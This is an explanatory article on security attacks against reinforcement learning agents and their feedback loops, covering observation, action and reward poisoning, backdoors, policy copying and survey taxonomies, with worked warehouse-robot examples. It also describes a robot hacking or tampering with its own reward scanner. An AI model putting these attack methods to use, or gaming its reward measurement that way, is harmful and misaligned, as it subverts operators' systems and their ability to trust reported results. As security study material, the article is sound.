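# Attacks on deployed reinforcement learning agents and on their feedback loops

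## How a reinforcement learning agent works and which signals an attacker can reach

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that score well. Engineers have used it to play Go, steer balloons through the stratosphere, match passengers with drivers and suggest code to programmers. These agents depend on outside signals, such as sensor readings, messages and scores. Someone who can alter those signals can change what an agent does without touching its code and, if the agent is still learning, can also change what it will do later.

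### One turn of the cycle

Take a robot that carries boxes through a warehouse to a packing station. It has a camera, distance sensors, a battery gauge, wheels and a gripper, and a learned program decides where it goes. Each time step runs as follows.

1. The sensors send the program an observation: an image of the aisle, the distance to nearby obstacles, the battery charge.
2. The program selects an action, such as driving forward, turning left, gripping a box or returning to the charger.
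3. The motors carry out the action and the warehouse moves into its next state. The robot is a metre further on, the battery holds a little less charge, and a second robot has entered the aisle.
4. The program receives a reward: +1 if the robot has just delivered a box, −3 if the battery has run flat and a worker must come to the rescue, 0 otherwise. Then the next observation arrives.

The rewards copy those of a can-collecting robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto (2018). The chapter treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including the robot's sensors, its motors and the calculation of its reward. The agent is only the software that turns observations into actions.

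This is the right boundary to use for security, because all of the software's information about the warehouse and its own success arrives over paths that someone else might control. The path that carries information about the world is the observation channel.

### Policy, return and Q-value

The usual mathematical model of the cycle is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. For example, when the warehouse robot sets off for another box on a low battery, its charge might last with probability β and run out with probability 1 − β.

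"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future. A list of the other robots' positions would not meet this requirement if their speed also mattered.

A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule by which the agent turns a state into an action; it gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The agent's aim is a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counted for less:

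Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

With γ = 0 the agent pursues only the next reward, and as γ approaches 1 it gives later rewards nearly as much weight as immediate ones. Discounting also keeps the sum finite for a robot that never stops working. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the robot is at a junction, holding a box. It will deliver the box on the second step if it turns left and on the fifth if it turns right. With γ = 0.9, and counting only this delivery, the left turn has a Q-value of 0.9 and the right turn has a Q-value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value turns left.

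Agents estimate such numbers from experience. The simplest method averages the returns that followed each action in each state, and these averages approach the true values as the agent tries each action more times in each state. A real warehouse has far too many states for a table of averages, so deep reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of a neural network during training and uses the network to compute the Q-values. Other methods train a network to output the policy directly, and many methods combine the two approaches.

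So far the robot has seen the whole state, but real robots do not. A worker may be standing behind the shelf, for example. A partially observable Markov decision process accounts for this by adding a set of observations and the probability of each one given the true state. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes an agent that maintains a belief state, which is an estimate of how likely each true state is, and updates it after every action and observation. A false reading can therefore distort the estimate until later readings correct it.

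### Frozen agents and learning agents

Most agents stop learning once they are deployed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this the "train-then-fix" paradigm in *Position*. Their examples include AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the policies that have controlled stratospheric balloons and experimental fusion reactors. All of them were trained at length and then ran as frozen agents, meaning their weights no longer changed after release.

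A learning agent keeps updating itself from experience after release. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning problems as those in which the best agents never stop learning. Cursor Tab, a commercial code completion tool, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from its users' responses. Behdin and colleagues put its cycle of release and data collection at 1.5 to 2 hours. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a system that matches drivers with riders and updates its estimates from the outcomes. Both systems contain a feedback loop, in which the agent's behaviour produces rewards or ratings that change its later behaviour.

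False rewards can change an agent's behavior only if the agent is still learning. A frozen policy chooses actions from the observation and doesn't use the reward. If someone falsifies the warehouse robot's delivery count, a frozen robot takes the same turns as before, and only the operator's records are wrong. A learning robot uses the reward to update its estimates. Suppose an attacker adds a false bonus of 0.3 to every right turn at the junction. The estimate for turning right climbs from 0.66 towards 0.96, passes the 0.9 for turning left, and the robot starts to take the longer route. It continues to do so after the bonus stops, until enough accurate rewards have brought the estimate back down.

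False rewards can affect some agents even when their weights are frozen. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) studies networks that receive a record of their past states, actions and rewards as part of the input. The network uses this record to infer which action is best in an unfamiliar task. It learns without changing its weights, and a false reward in the record can alter its next action. Periodic retraining is another in-between case. An agent that is retrained every month has frozen weights during the month, but any reward that goes into the logs can shape the next version. In general, rewards can influence an agent if they reach anything on which its later actions depend.

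Freezing a policy lets its maker test it exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release. Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing is still not the safe choice, because parts wear and demand shifts, so a fixed policy either degrades or needs people to step in, which carries its own risks. Their argument covers only deployments in which the reward signal exists "and can be trusted", and an attacker on the feedback loop removes that condition. Freezing prevents attacks through the reward signal, but it also stops the agent from adapting and leaves the other attack routes open.

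### Points of access around the cycle

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies four moments in each time step when information passes between the agent and its environment. At each one, an attacker could replace the true information with something else. Other agents in the same space give an attacker a fifth route, which *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) groups with changes to the environment.

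| What the attacker changes | In the warehouse | What follows directly |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | A pallet blocks the aisle | New observation, reward and next state |
| Observation | A sensor reports a clear aisle that is in fact blocked | An action that suits a situation that does not exist |
| Action | The motors receive "right" when the policy chose "left" | Reward and next state of the wrong action |
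| Reward | The counter credits a box that never arrived | Nothing in the warehouse; later behaviour, if the agent learns |
| Another agent's behaviour | A second robot manoeuvres in the first one's path | As for surroundings, and the second robot can keep reacting |

The first two rows can look the same to the agent but need different protection. If someone moves a pallet, the sensor readings are still accurate, so checking the integrity of the sensor data will not reveal a fault. If someone forges a reading, the warehouse itself is unchanged, and a second, independent sensor could reveal the error. Moving a pallet requires physical access to it, while forging a reading requires some control over the sensor or its connection.

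An attacker who changes the agent's actions after it has chosen them bypasses the policy. The agent may choose a good action and still end up in the wrong aisle. An agent that is still learning will then attribute the outcome to the action it chose, unless it can tell that the motors carried out a different one.

An attacker may have access to several of these points at once, and the boundaries between them depend on how engineers built the system. Demontis and colleagues note that some recent self-driving systems use one network to turn raw sensor data into driving commands, with no clear separation between perceiving, planning and steering. Tampering with what such a car perceives therefore also affects its planning. Wu and colleagues also list the policy itself as a target. Attacking it requires access to the model rather than to a signal in the cycle.

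### Goals

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts the goals of attacks on machine learning into three groups. An integrity attack makes the system perform against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. An availability attack disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the service. A privacy attack extracts restricted information about the training data or the model.

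In the warehouse, an attack that makes the robot deliver boxes to the wrong bay is an integrity attack, and one that makes its program respond too slowly to be useful is an availability attack. A competitor who watches the robot long enough to train a copy of its policy has carried out a privacy attack. Definitions of integrity and availability attacks vary. Demontis and colleagues count an attack that only lowers a trained agent's return as an integrity violation, and they reserve availability for attacks that stop an agent from learning its task. NIST also includes attacks on finished systems under availability, such as queries that drive up a model's energy use or response time.

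Two aims recur in attacks on integrity, and McMahan and colleagues express both by giving the attacker a reward function. The first aim is to reduce the agent's reward, so the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's. The second is to make the agent follow a target policy, so the attacker receives 1 whenever the agent's action matches that policy and 0 otherwise. The second aim can be harder for an operator to notice. A target policy might misroute one customer's boxes and handle all the others properly, and the robot's total return would barely change.

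### Knowledge

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the network's structure and weights. It can use these to compute which small change to an input would shift the output most. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. For example, it may know the network's structure but not its weights, or it may be able to watch states and rewards without knowing the learning algorithm.

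Demontis and colleagues call it unrealistic for an attacker to have full knowledge of the target, but researchers still assume such a white-box attacker in order to study the worst case. A defence that survives a white-box attacker should also survive a less informed one. An attacker without access to the target can still train a substitute model, develop an attack against it and use that attack on the target. This often works because different models tend to share weaknesses.

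An attacker's knowledge of an agent doesn't determine which signals they can tamper with. For example, they may have a full copy of the robot's network but access to only one distance sensor.

### Budget

An attacker with no limits is of little interest, since anyone who can rewrite every image from a robot's camera can make the robot do almost anything and will probably set off an alarm. So researchers set an attack budget, a limit on how much or how often the attacker may change a signal. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a common type of budget, which limits the size of each change. At each step t, the attacker adds a perturbation δₜ to the true state sₜ, and the agent receives sₜ + δₜ. The size of δₜ can be at most some number ε (epsilon).

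Three definitions of "size" are in general use. Suppose the robot has three distance sensors and an attacker shifts their readings by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1 metres.

- The ℓ∞ size is the largest single change, here 0.1.
- The ℓ2 size is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the summed squares, here about 0.17.
- The ℓ0 size is the number of readings that differ, here 3.

A second attacker leaves two sensors alone and shifts the third by half a metre. This perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 0.5 and an ℓ0 size of 1. A limit of 0.2 on the ℓ∞ size permits only the first attack, while a limit of one altered sensor permits only the second. So readers can interpret a claim that an agent withstands perturbations "up to ε" only if they know the measure and the units.

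An attacker who can change the input only slightly can still change the agent's behaviour a great deal. When two actions have nearly equal Q-values, a slight shift in a reading can reverse their ranking and send the robot down the other aisle.

The bound is a proxy for whether anyone would notice the change, which is harder to measure. It works well enough for faint noise in an image but badly for a pallet, which changes thousands of pixels and looks normal in a warehouse. McMahan and colleagues take a more flexible approach. For every true state, observation, action or reward, they specify the set of replacements available to the attacker, and that set may depend on what has already happened within the step.

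An attacker's budget also limits how often it can tamper with a signal. In the model that Sasnauskas and colleagues use for false rewards, the attacker has a fixed probability of being able to replace the reward at each step, and it incurs a penalty if the average reward for an action drifts too far from its true value. The limit on size is therefore soft, because the attacker can exceed it and accept the penalty. Two attacks that each halve the warehouse robot's return may differ greatly in how impressive they are if one shifted every distance reading by a centimetre and the other blanked the camera on every tenth step.

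## What makes an attack deployment-phase or training-time

A training-time attack happens before an agent's release and changes the data, rewards or code it learns from, while a deployment-phase attack happens after release. The distinction is simple for an agent that stops learning once it is released. But an agent that keeps learning is deployed and in training at the same time, and researchers classify attacks on it in different ways.

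### Where the taxonomies draw the line

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of a predictive model into a training stage and a deployment stage. During training, an attacker may control some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm, and all such attacks are forms of poisoning. At the deployment stage the model "is already trained", and an attacker can feed it inputs designed to produce errors, slow it down or extract private information.

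This two-stage division suits an image classifier, which receives unlabelled pictures after release and gets no feedback on its answers. Vassilev and colleagues also mention reinforcement learning as a way to train a model, but their two stages do not cover an agent that learns while it works.

Demontis and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker can change. Their survey, whose latest version covers 86 studies, defines a training-time attack as one in which the attacker can modify what the agent learns. In a test-time attack, the attacker can act only against an agent that has finished training. They sort the attackers' goals in the same way.

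| What the attacker can change | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to a trained agent | Steer the agent to a chosen state; minimise its return | – | Copy the agent's policy |
| Training data | Plant a backdoor; teach a target policy for some observations | Teach a target policy for all observations; keep the agent from learning the intended policy | – |

An attack that imposes a target policy can violate either integrity or availability. If poisoned rewards teach a car to drive on the left in a country that drives on the right, the car has learned a consistent policy but is useless for its purpose, so the attack violates availability. If the car follows the attacker's policy only for certain observations, it still works most of the time, so the attack violates integrity.

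In *The Faults in Our π∗s*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) place an attack in the inference phase, their name for the period of use, if it tampers with neither the learned policy nor the experience data. Experience data is the record of past observations, actions and rewards from which many agents learn. An attacker can corrupt it by injecting experiences that would not otherwise have occurred or by modifying the contents of real ones. In their example of poisoning, spammers label their messages as harmless, and a spam filter in everyday use gets worse when its operators retrain it on the new labels.

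Other surveys sort attacks mainly by the part of the decision process the attacker targets. Ilahi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use four groups: attacks on the state, the action, the reward and the model. They mention the split between training and inference but do not base the groups on it. Wu and colleagues use the same four. This arrangement helps an engineer who wants to find everything that can go wrong with a sensor, but it groups very different attacks together. For example, Wu and colleagues' group for altered observations includes both small changes to what a trained agent sees and MARNet, a method that plants a backdoor in a team of agents.

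Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, cover only attacks at execution time, with an emphasis on systems of several agents. From 57 papers they derive five attack vectors:

- altering an agent's action
- altering its observation
- intercepting and changing messages between agents
- sending harmful messages from an agent that the attacker controls
- acting in the shared environment so as to create situations that the target handles badly, which they call natural adversarial examples

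They devised this scheme because earlier ones, including that of Ilahi and colleagues, had no suitable category for attacks on communication or for adversarial policies. An attacker using an adversarial policy acts in a shared environment in ways that make another agent fail.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model of the agent and its environment to describe each attack by which element the attacker perturbs, which component of the model changes as a result, and what the attacker wants. Perturbing an observation alters the observation function. Perturbing the action, the current state, the next state or the transition between them alters the dynamics, meaning the probability of each outcome. The paper leaves out changes to the reward function, which it says is "only used during training".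 That is true of a frozen agent, but an agent that keeps learning after deployment still uses its reward function. Behzadan and Munir do list a study of test-time attacks on the reward.

ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, takes its structure from ordinary computer security. It groups techniques by tactic, the attacker's immediate purpose at one step of an intrusion, such as reconnaissance, gaining access, or persistence (keeping that access). It lists training-data poisoning under both persistence and the preparation of resources.

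| Taxonomy | Sorts attacks by | Treatment of timing |
|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | Phase, attacker's knowledge, signal under attack | Inference-time attacks leave the policy and experience data alone |
| Ilahi and colleagues | State, action, reward or model | A separate distinction outside the four groups |
| Standen and colleagues | Attack vector, attacker's information, objective | Covers execution time only |
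| Schott and colleagues | Element perturbed, component altered, objective | Excludes rewards as a matter of training |
| Wu and colleagues | State, action, reward or model | Puts both kinds in the same groups |
| Demontis and colleagues | Type of agent; attacker's timing, actions, knowledge and goal | Depends on whether the attacker can change what the agent learns |
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Learning method and stage; attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge | Deployed models have finished training |
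| MITRE ATLAS | Tactic | Follows the steps of an intrusion |

These schemes differ on how to classify a false rating that reaches a learning agent after its release. It is a deployment-phase attack by date, but a training-time attack under the definitions of Demontis and colleagues and of Behzadan and Munir, because it changes what the agent learns. It falls outside Schott and colleagues' scope, and in the NIST scheme it is poisoning at a stage when the model should no longer be learning.

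### Agents that learn in service

An attacker can corrupt training data without access to it. As Behzadan and Munir point out, when someone tampers with an agent's motors, the mismatch between the chosen action and its result ends up in the experience data. A forged observation can enter the data the same way. If the agent is still learning, an attack on a single decision may therefore affect later ones.

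Updating a policy in batches can have the same effect after a delay. Demontis and colleagues note that carmakers may periodically update the policies in vehicles already on the road. If they train the next version on recordings from those vehicles, an attack on the current policy may also be a training-time attack on the next one.

The learning method affects how long false experience stays in use. On-policy methods learn from the actions of the current policy and typically discard each batch afterwards. Off-policy methods can learn from older experience, so many keep a large memory and draw records from it at random. If a robot acts once a second and its memory holds the last million steps, a false record stays in memory for about eleven and a half days, and the robot may learn from it several times. Demontis and colleagues record the learning method for each attack they list because it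 determines whether poisoning can take effect at once.

### Feedback loops in the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, including software for screening job applicants. If such a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations, which the article calls "feedback loops". For example, a hiring tool that learns from the careers of the people it selected gets no data on how the rejected applicants would have done.

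That loop can go wrong without an attacker. A separate paragraph of Article 15 deals with unauthorised outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It lists data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

False feedback from an attacker partly fits both provisions, because it travels through a feedback loop but starts with a hostile input rather than the system's own bias. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and sets no cut-off date. On that reading, clicks that update the weights of a live system are training data, and corrupting them is data poisoning. Text that a system stores and reads later, without changing its weights, would not be training data.

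These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's own list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

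### Three questions to ask of each case

Since the labels vary, it is more informative to describe an attack by the answers to three questions.

1. When does the attacker act, before or after the release of the version in question?
2. What changes: one decision, information that the agent stores, or the weights?
3. How long does the change last once the attacker stops?

An attacker shifts one distance reading on a deployed warehouse robot. If the robot's weights are frozen and its program uses only the latest reading, the attack changes one decision and ends with the next accurate reading. If the program maintains a belief state, the error lasts until later readings correct it. If the robot is still learning, the false reading can also affect its weights.

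A sensor may also supply the reward. Behzadan and Munir give the example of a self-driving car whose reward depends on its distance from the destination, as measured by GPS. A false GPS signal produces false rewards, and the car can learn from them to navigate badly. The attacker falsifies the sensor in the same way in all these cases and may not know how the target works.

The physical consequences of an attack can outlast any change in the agent. Schott and colleagues point out that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision, whereas altered dynamics affect everything that follows. A robot that falls down a staircase because of a false sensor reading may still be at the bottom after the sensor recovers. The third question is whether the agent itself has changed, so that the robot would still make worse decisions than before if someone put it back at its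 starting point.

In an attack on a recommender that learns from clicks, the attacker controls some user accounts and acts after release. The false clicks change the recommender's weights, or stored estimates that serve the same purpose. How long the change lasts depends on its direction. In a simple example, the recommender estimates how often people click on each item, and after every showing it moves the estimate 1% of the way towards the new result. If an item with a true click rate of 5% receives 50 false clicks in a row, its estimate rises to about 43%. Once the false clicks stop, the error halves on average with every 69 showings to genuine users and falls below one percentage point after about 360. These showings accumulate quickly because the item looks popular and the recommender shows it often.

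An attack that lowers an estimate may do more lasting harm. If the attacker's accounts view the item 50 times without clicking, the estimate falls only from 5% to 3%, but that is enough for another item at 4% to replace it. The recommender then stops showing the first item and receives no new evidence about it. The error remains indefinitely unless the recommender sometimes shows items with lower estimates.

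Suppose a company retrains its chatbot every three months on user ratings, and an attacker submits false ratings in January. At first the ratings only change a log, and the chatbot answers as before. In April the company trains a new version on the log, and the false ratings influence its weights. The attacker acted while the January version was deployed, but the ratings are a training-time attack on the April version, so the first question has to specify a version. Deleting the ratings in February would prevent the damage, but deleting them in May would leave the April weights unchanged, and the company would have to retrain the model or return to the earlier version.

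In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants hidden behaviour in the policy's weights before release. After release, someone presents the trigger, and the policy makes the decision the attacker wanted. These two steps may be months apart, and different people may carry them out. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs during use, although an attacker who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor. Removing the trigger from the agent's surroundings stops the immediate incident, but the backdoor remains until someone replaces or repairs the weights.

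### Copying a policy by watching

Some deployment-phase attackers don't try to change the agent's behaviour. In policy copying, also known as model stealing or model extraction, the attacker watches a deployed agent and trains a second one to behave like it. Ilahi and colleagues, like Behzadan and Munir, class attempts to extract information about an agent as passive attacks and attempts to change its behaviour as active attacks.

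Demontis and colleagues found only one study, by Chen and colleagues, that copied reinforcement learning agents. The attacker could observe the target's actions in its environment but had no access to its internals. Chen and colleagues first identified the family of algorithms used to train the target, then used imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce the behaviour it observes. The copies scored highly on both accuracy (performing at least as well as the original) and fidelity (behaving in the same way and making the same errors).

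An attacker can also use a faithful copy as the substitute model for developing further attacks. Copying an agent doesn't change its decisions, stored information or weights, so the third question must be asked about the copy. A copy of a frozen agent stays accurate until the owner replaces the policy. A copy of a learning agent gradually becomes less accurate as the agent changes, although the attacker still keeps whatever value the earlier policy had.

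### Attacks, reward hacking and ordinary change

Standen and colleagues define an adversarial attack as an intentional manipulation of the environment that reduces the target's performance and makes it act irrationally or against its own interests. Intention is the important part of this definition. Requiring reduced performance would exclude some of the cases above. A seller who pushes one product up a recommender's rankings may leave the total number of clicks unchanged, and copying a policy does not affect the target's performance.

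In reward hacking, the agent itself exploits a flaw in its reward, with no outside attacker involved. For example, a warehouse might credit its robot with +1 whenever a box passes the scanner at the packing station. A learning robot could discover that it scores better by carrying one box back and forth past the scanner than by fetching new ones. The scanner works properly, and the reward is exactly what the designers specified. If a worker waves a box in front of the scanner to earn credit for an idle robot, the counter shows a similar surplus, but this is an attack. Crediting each box only once would stop the robot's trick, but the worker could still earn false credit by fetching another box.

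An agent can also tamper with the equipment that measures its success, for instance by knocking the scanner so that it counts shadows as boxes. Many researchers treat this as a kind of reward hacking, but this robot has changed the measurement itself, while the robot with the single box exploited a measurement that worked as designed.

Behzadan and Munir use a general formula for corrupted rewards:

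R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

Here Ṙ(s) is the true reward in state s, Cₛ is a corruption function, and R̂(s) is the reward the agent receives. The formula applies to a faulty scanner, a tampering robot and a dishonest worker because it has no term for the cause of the corruption. It covers the robot with the single box only if the "true" reward is what the designers wanted rather than what they wrote down.

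Attacks and reward hacking can also occur together. An outsider who knows about the flaw could attack the robot by leaving a box beside the scanner every morning and waiting for the robot to discover the trick and hack its reward.

Security also differs from safe reinforcement learning, which aims to keep agents from learning behaviour that breaks set rules, because security involves an adversary. Behzadan and Munir explain that an attacker who falsifies sensor readings can make even an agent with a provably safe policy collide. Conversely, Vassilev and colleagues exclude from their taxonomy failures caused by design flaws rather than an adversary.

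Schott and colleagues note that the same altered observation may come from an attacker, a failing sensor or a difference between the training simulator and the real world. Training an agent to withstand hostile changes can therefore help with accidental ones too, but hostile changes can be riskier. Suppose a trip through the warehouse involves 100 sensor readings, and a false reading matters only at one junction. If one reading in 100 fails at random, about one trip in 100 goes wrong. An attacker who can falsify one reading per trip can target the junction and make every trip go wrong.

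An attack is hard to tell apart from an ordinary change using data alone. A sudden rush of clicks on umbrellas may come from a click farm or from shoppers responding to a storm. According to Behzadan and Munir, the main defence against poisoning in conventional machine learning has been to look for shifts in the distribution of the training data. But a reinforcement learning agent causes such shifts itself whenever it explores. Many agents also keep some randomness in their actions after training, so an odd action is weak evidence of an attack.

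## Altered observations

An observation attack changes the reading an agent receives and acts on, without changing the agent's surroundings. A misleading sticker on a shelf does not count, because it changes the surroundings.

In the simplest attack, the attacker changes the agent's observation at every time step, treating each step separately and keeping each change within a fixed limit. Attackers who also choose which time steps to attack can do more damage with fewer changes.

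### Why small changes are enough

Suppose an agent has 100 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and chooses between two actions, "left" and "right". It scores each action by multiplying every input by that action's weight for it and adding up the results, then takes the action with the higher score. The gap between the two scores is also a weighted sum of the inputs, where each weight is the difference between the two actions' weights for that input. In this example, each difference is either +0.1 or −0.1, and "left" currently leads by 0.15.

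An attacker now changes every input by 0.02, lowering it where the weight difference is positive and raising it where the difference is negative. Each change reduces the lead by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so the 100 changes reduce it by 0.2. The lead of 0.15 becomes a deficit of 0.05, so the agent turns right, although no input has changed by more than 2% of its range.

Random noise of the same size would almost never reverse the decision, because most of the moves would cancel out, leaving a typical shift in the lead of about 0.02. At least 88 of the 100 moves would have to go the wrong way by chance, the odds of which are roughly one in 10¹⁵. An agent that copes well with noisy sensors can therefore still be easy to attack.

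The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs. An agent playing Atari video games from four images of 84 × 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs. If the weight differences were still 0.1, a change of about 0.00005 per pixel would be enough. Real networks have smaller weights and are not linear, so this figure is only an illustration. But *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) points out that networks often behave linearly over surprisingly large ranges of input. A white-box attacker can use the network's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, much as the attacker above used the weights.

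### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this attack its standard mathematical form. They add two things to an ordinary Markov decision process: an adversary ν (nu), which replaces the true state s with a false one ν(s), and a set B(s) of the replacements it may use in state s. Each step then runs as follows:

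a ~ π(· | ν(s)), s′ ~ p(· | s, a), with ν(s) in B(s)

The policy chooses action a based on the false state, but the next state s′ depends on the true state. Observations can also mislead in a partially observable process, but their probabilities are fixed, whereas here the adversary picks the observation that is worst for the policy it faces.

For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the worst possible adversary satisfies this equation:

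Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

The adversary tries every permitted reading ŝ, works out which actions the policy would take in response, and keeps the reading that leads to the lowest return. In a small problem, repeating this calculation for all states converges on the true values. Zhang and colleagues also prove that finding the worst adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the actions are false readings and the reward is the negative of the agent's.

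Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder, and sometimes there isn't one. The proof uses a problem with three states and two actions. Action 2 earns a reward of 1 in state S₁, action 1 earns 1 in S₂ and S₃, and the other choices earn nothing. With γ = 0.99, earning 1 at every step gives a total discounted reward of 100. The adversary may present any state as any other.

| Policy | Value from S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
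|---|---|---|---|
| Action 2 in S₁, action 1 in S₂ and S₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin toss in every state | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 34 | 33 | 33 |

Without an adversary, the policy in the top row is the best and earns 100 from every state. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary can always show it a state that makes it choose the wrong action. The attack doesn't affect the coin-toss policy, which ignores the observation.

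To earn 100 from S₂ and S₃, a policy must take action 1 whatever it observes. But if that policy starts in S₁, it stays there forever and earns nothing, while the coin toss would have earned 50. So no policy is best from all three states, and a designer has to decide which states matter most.

This result applies to stationary policies, which use the same rule at every step and depend only on the current reading. Zhang and colleagues suggest that policies that also use past readings might do better. Such an agent could, for example, detect a reading that doesn't fit with where it was a moment ago.

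### The experiments of 2017

Huang and colleagues trained agents on the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates Q-values, and TRPO and A3C, which train a policy directly. They then froze the agents and altered the images the agents received. In many cases, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more. The DQN agents were the most vulnerable.

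Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the altered image would erase a change of 0.001. An attacker would have to change the pixel values after the camera had digitised the picture, which requires access to the software between the camera and the policy.

The largest losses came from an attack that changed a few pixels by a lot. In one Pong image, it added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. A person would notice the fake ball, but the changed pixels would remain if the image were saved to a file.

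Huang and colleagues also tested how well changes computed on a substitute model transfer to the target. The changes worked best when computed on the target's own network, less well on another network trained with the same algorithm, and least well when the algorithm differed too. Even then, the changes lowered scores substantially in most of the games.

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) found the same effect in DQN agents playing Pong. More than 70% of the changes computed on one network also affected a second network with a similar design. The second network had learned from the same stored games, which probably made the changes transfer more easily than they would for an outside attacker.

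In their main experiment the target was still learning, so the altered images also affected its later behaviour. The attacker trained a policy to lose at Pong, then altered the target's images so that a copy of its network would choose the losing policy's actions. The target's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked agent and stayed there. The paper shows this drop as a curve and doesn't give a number for the size of the changes to the images, so its results are hard to compare with those of Huang and colleagues.

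### Attacks built from recordings of safe behaviour

Attackers usually copy a policy by watching or querying the target. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* that 20 recorded runs of safe behaviour can be enough to copy one. Their targets are robot controllers trained by safe reinforcement learning, with a limit on the number of safety violations.

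The attacker builds three models from the recordings and from practice in a simulator of the same task. One estimates which situations the safe robot avoids, another approximates the unknown controller, and the third predicts the robot's next reading. The attacker uses these models to search for small changes that would push the robot towards the situations it normally avoids. The attacker never sees the real controller's weights and doesn't test candidate changes on that controller.

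Fan and colleagues tested the attack on five simulated tasks with three budgets each. In 12 of these 15 cases, it caused more violations than random changes of the same size. In the other three, all at small or medium budgets, random changes caused more violations.

In many of these attacks, the robots still performed their tasks. In a simulated driving task, the largest attack budget reduced the car's return by 4%, but the car went from almost never speeding to speeding on about 12 steps per drive. A simulated drone went from no violations to breaking its position or speed limits on about 256 of 300 steps, yet it still earned 85% of its normal return. An operator who monitored only the return could miss both attacks.

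The total number of violations can also be misleading. On another drone task, larger budgets caused more violations per step, but they also ended many flights early, which lowered the total. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting return, violations and early endings together.

Across 11 pairs of independently trained controllers, recordings of one controller worked about as well for attacking the other as the target's own recordings did. A robot whose owner keeps its logs private is therefore still exposed if someone else has published recordings of the same task.

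### A test on a physical robot

The 2017 experiments used only video games. Fan and colleagues also tested their attack on a small, real wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. An encoder compresses each camera image into 128 numbers, the robot adds its measured speed and turning rate, and the policy converts these 130 numbers into throttle and steering.

| Change to the robot's 130 inputs, each by at most 0.1 | Runs in which it left the track |
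|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Random | 0 of 5 |
| Attack built from recordings | 17 of 19 |
| Same method, with access to the policy's gradients | 5 of 5 |

Half of the runs under the recordings-based attack lasted no more than 93 of the planned 300 steps. Random noise of the same size did little harm, so the damage depended on the direction of the changes, as in the linear example.

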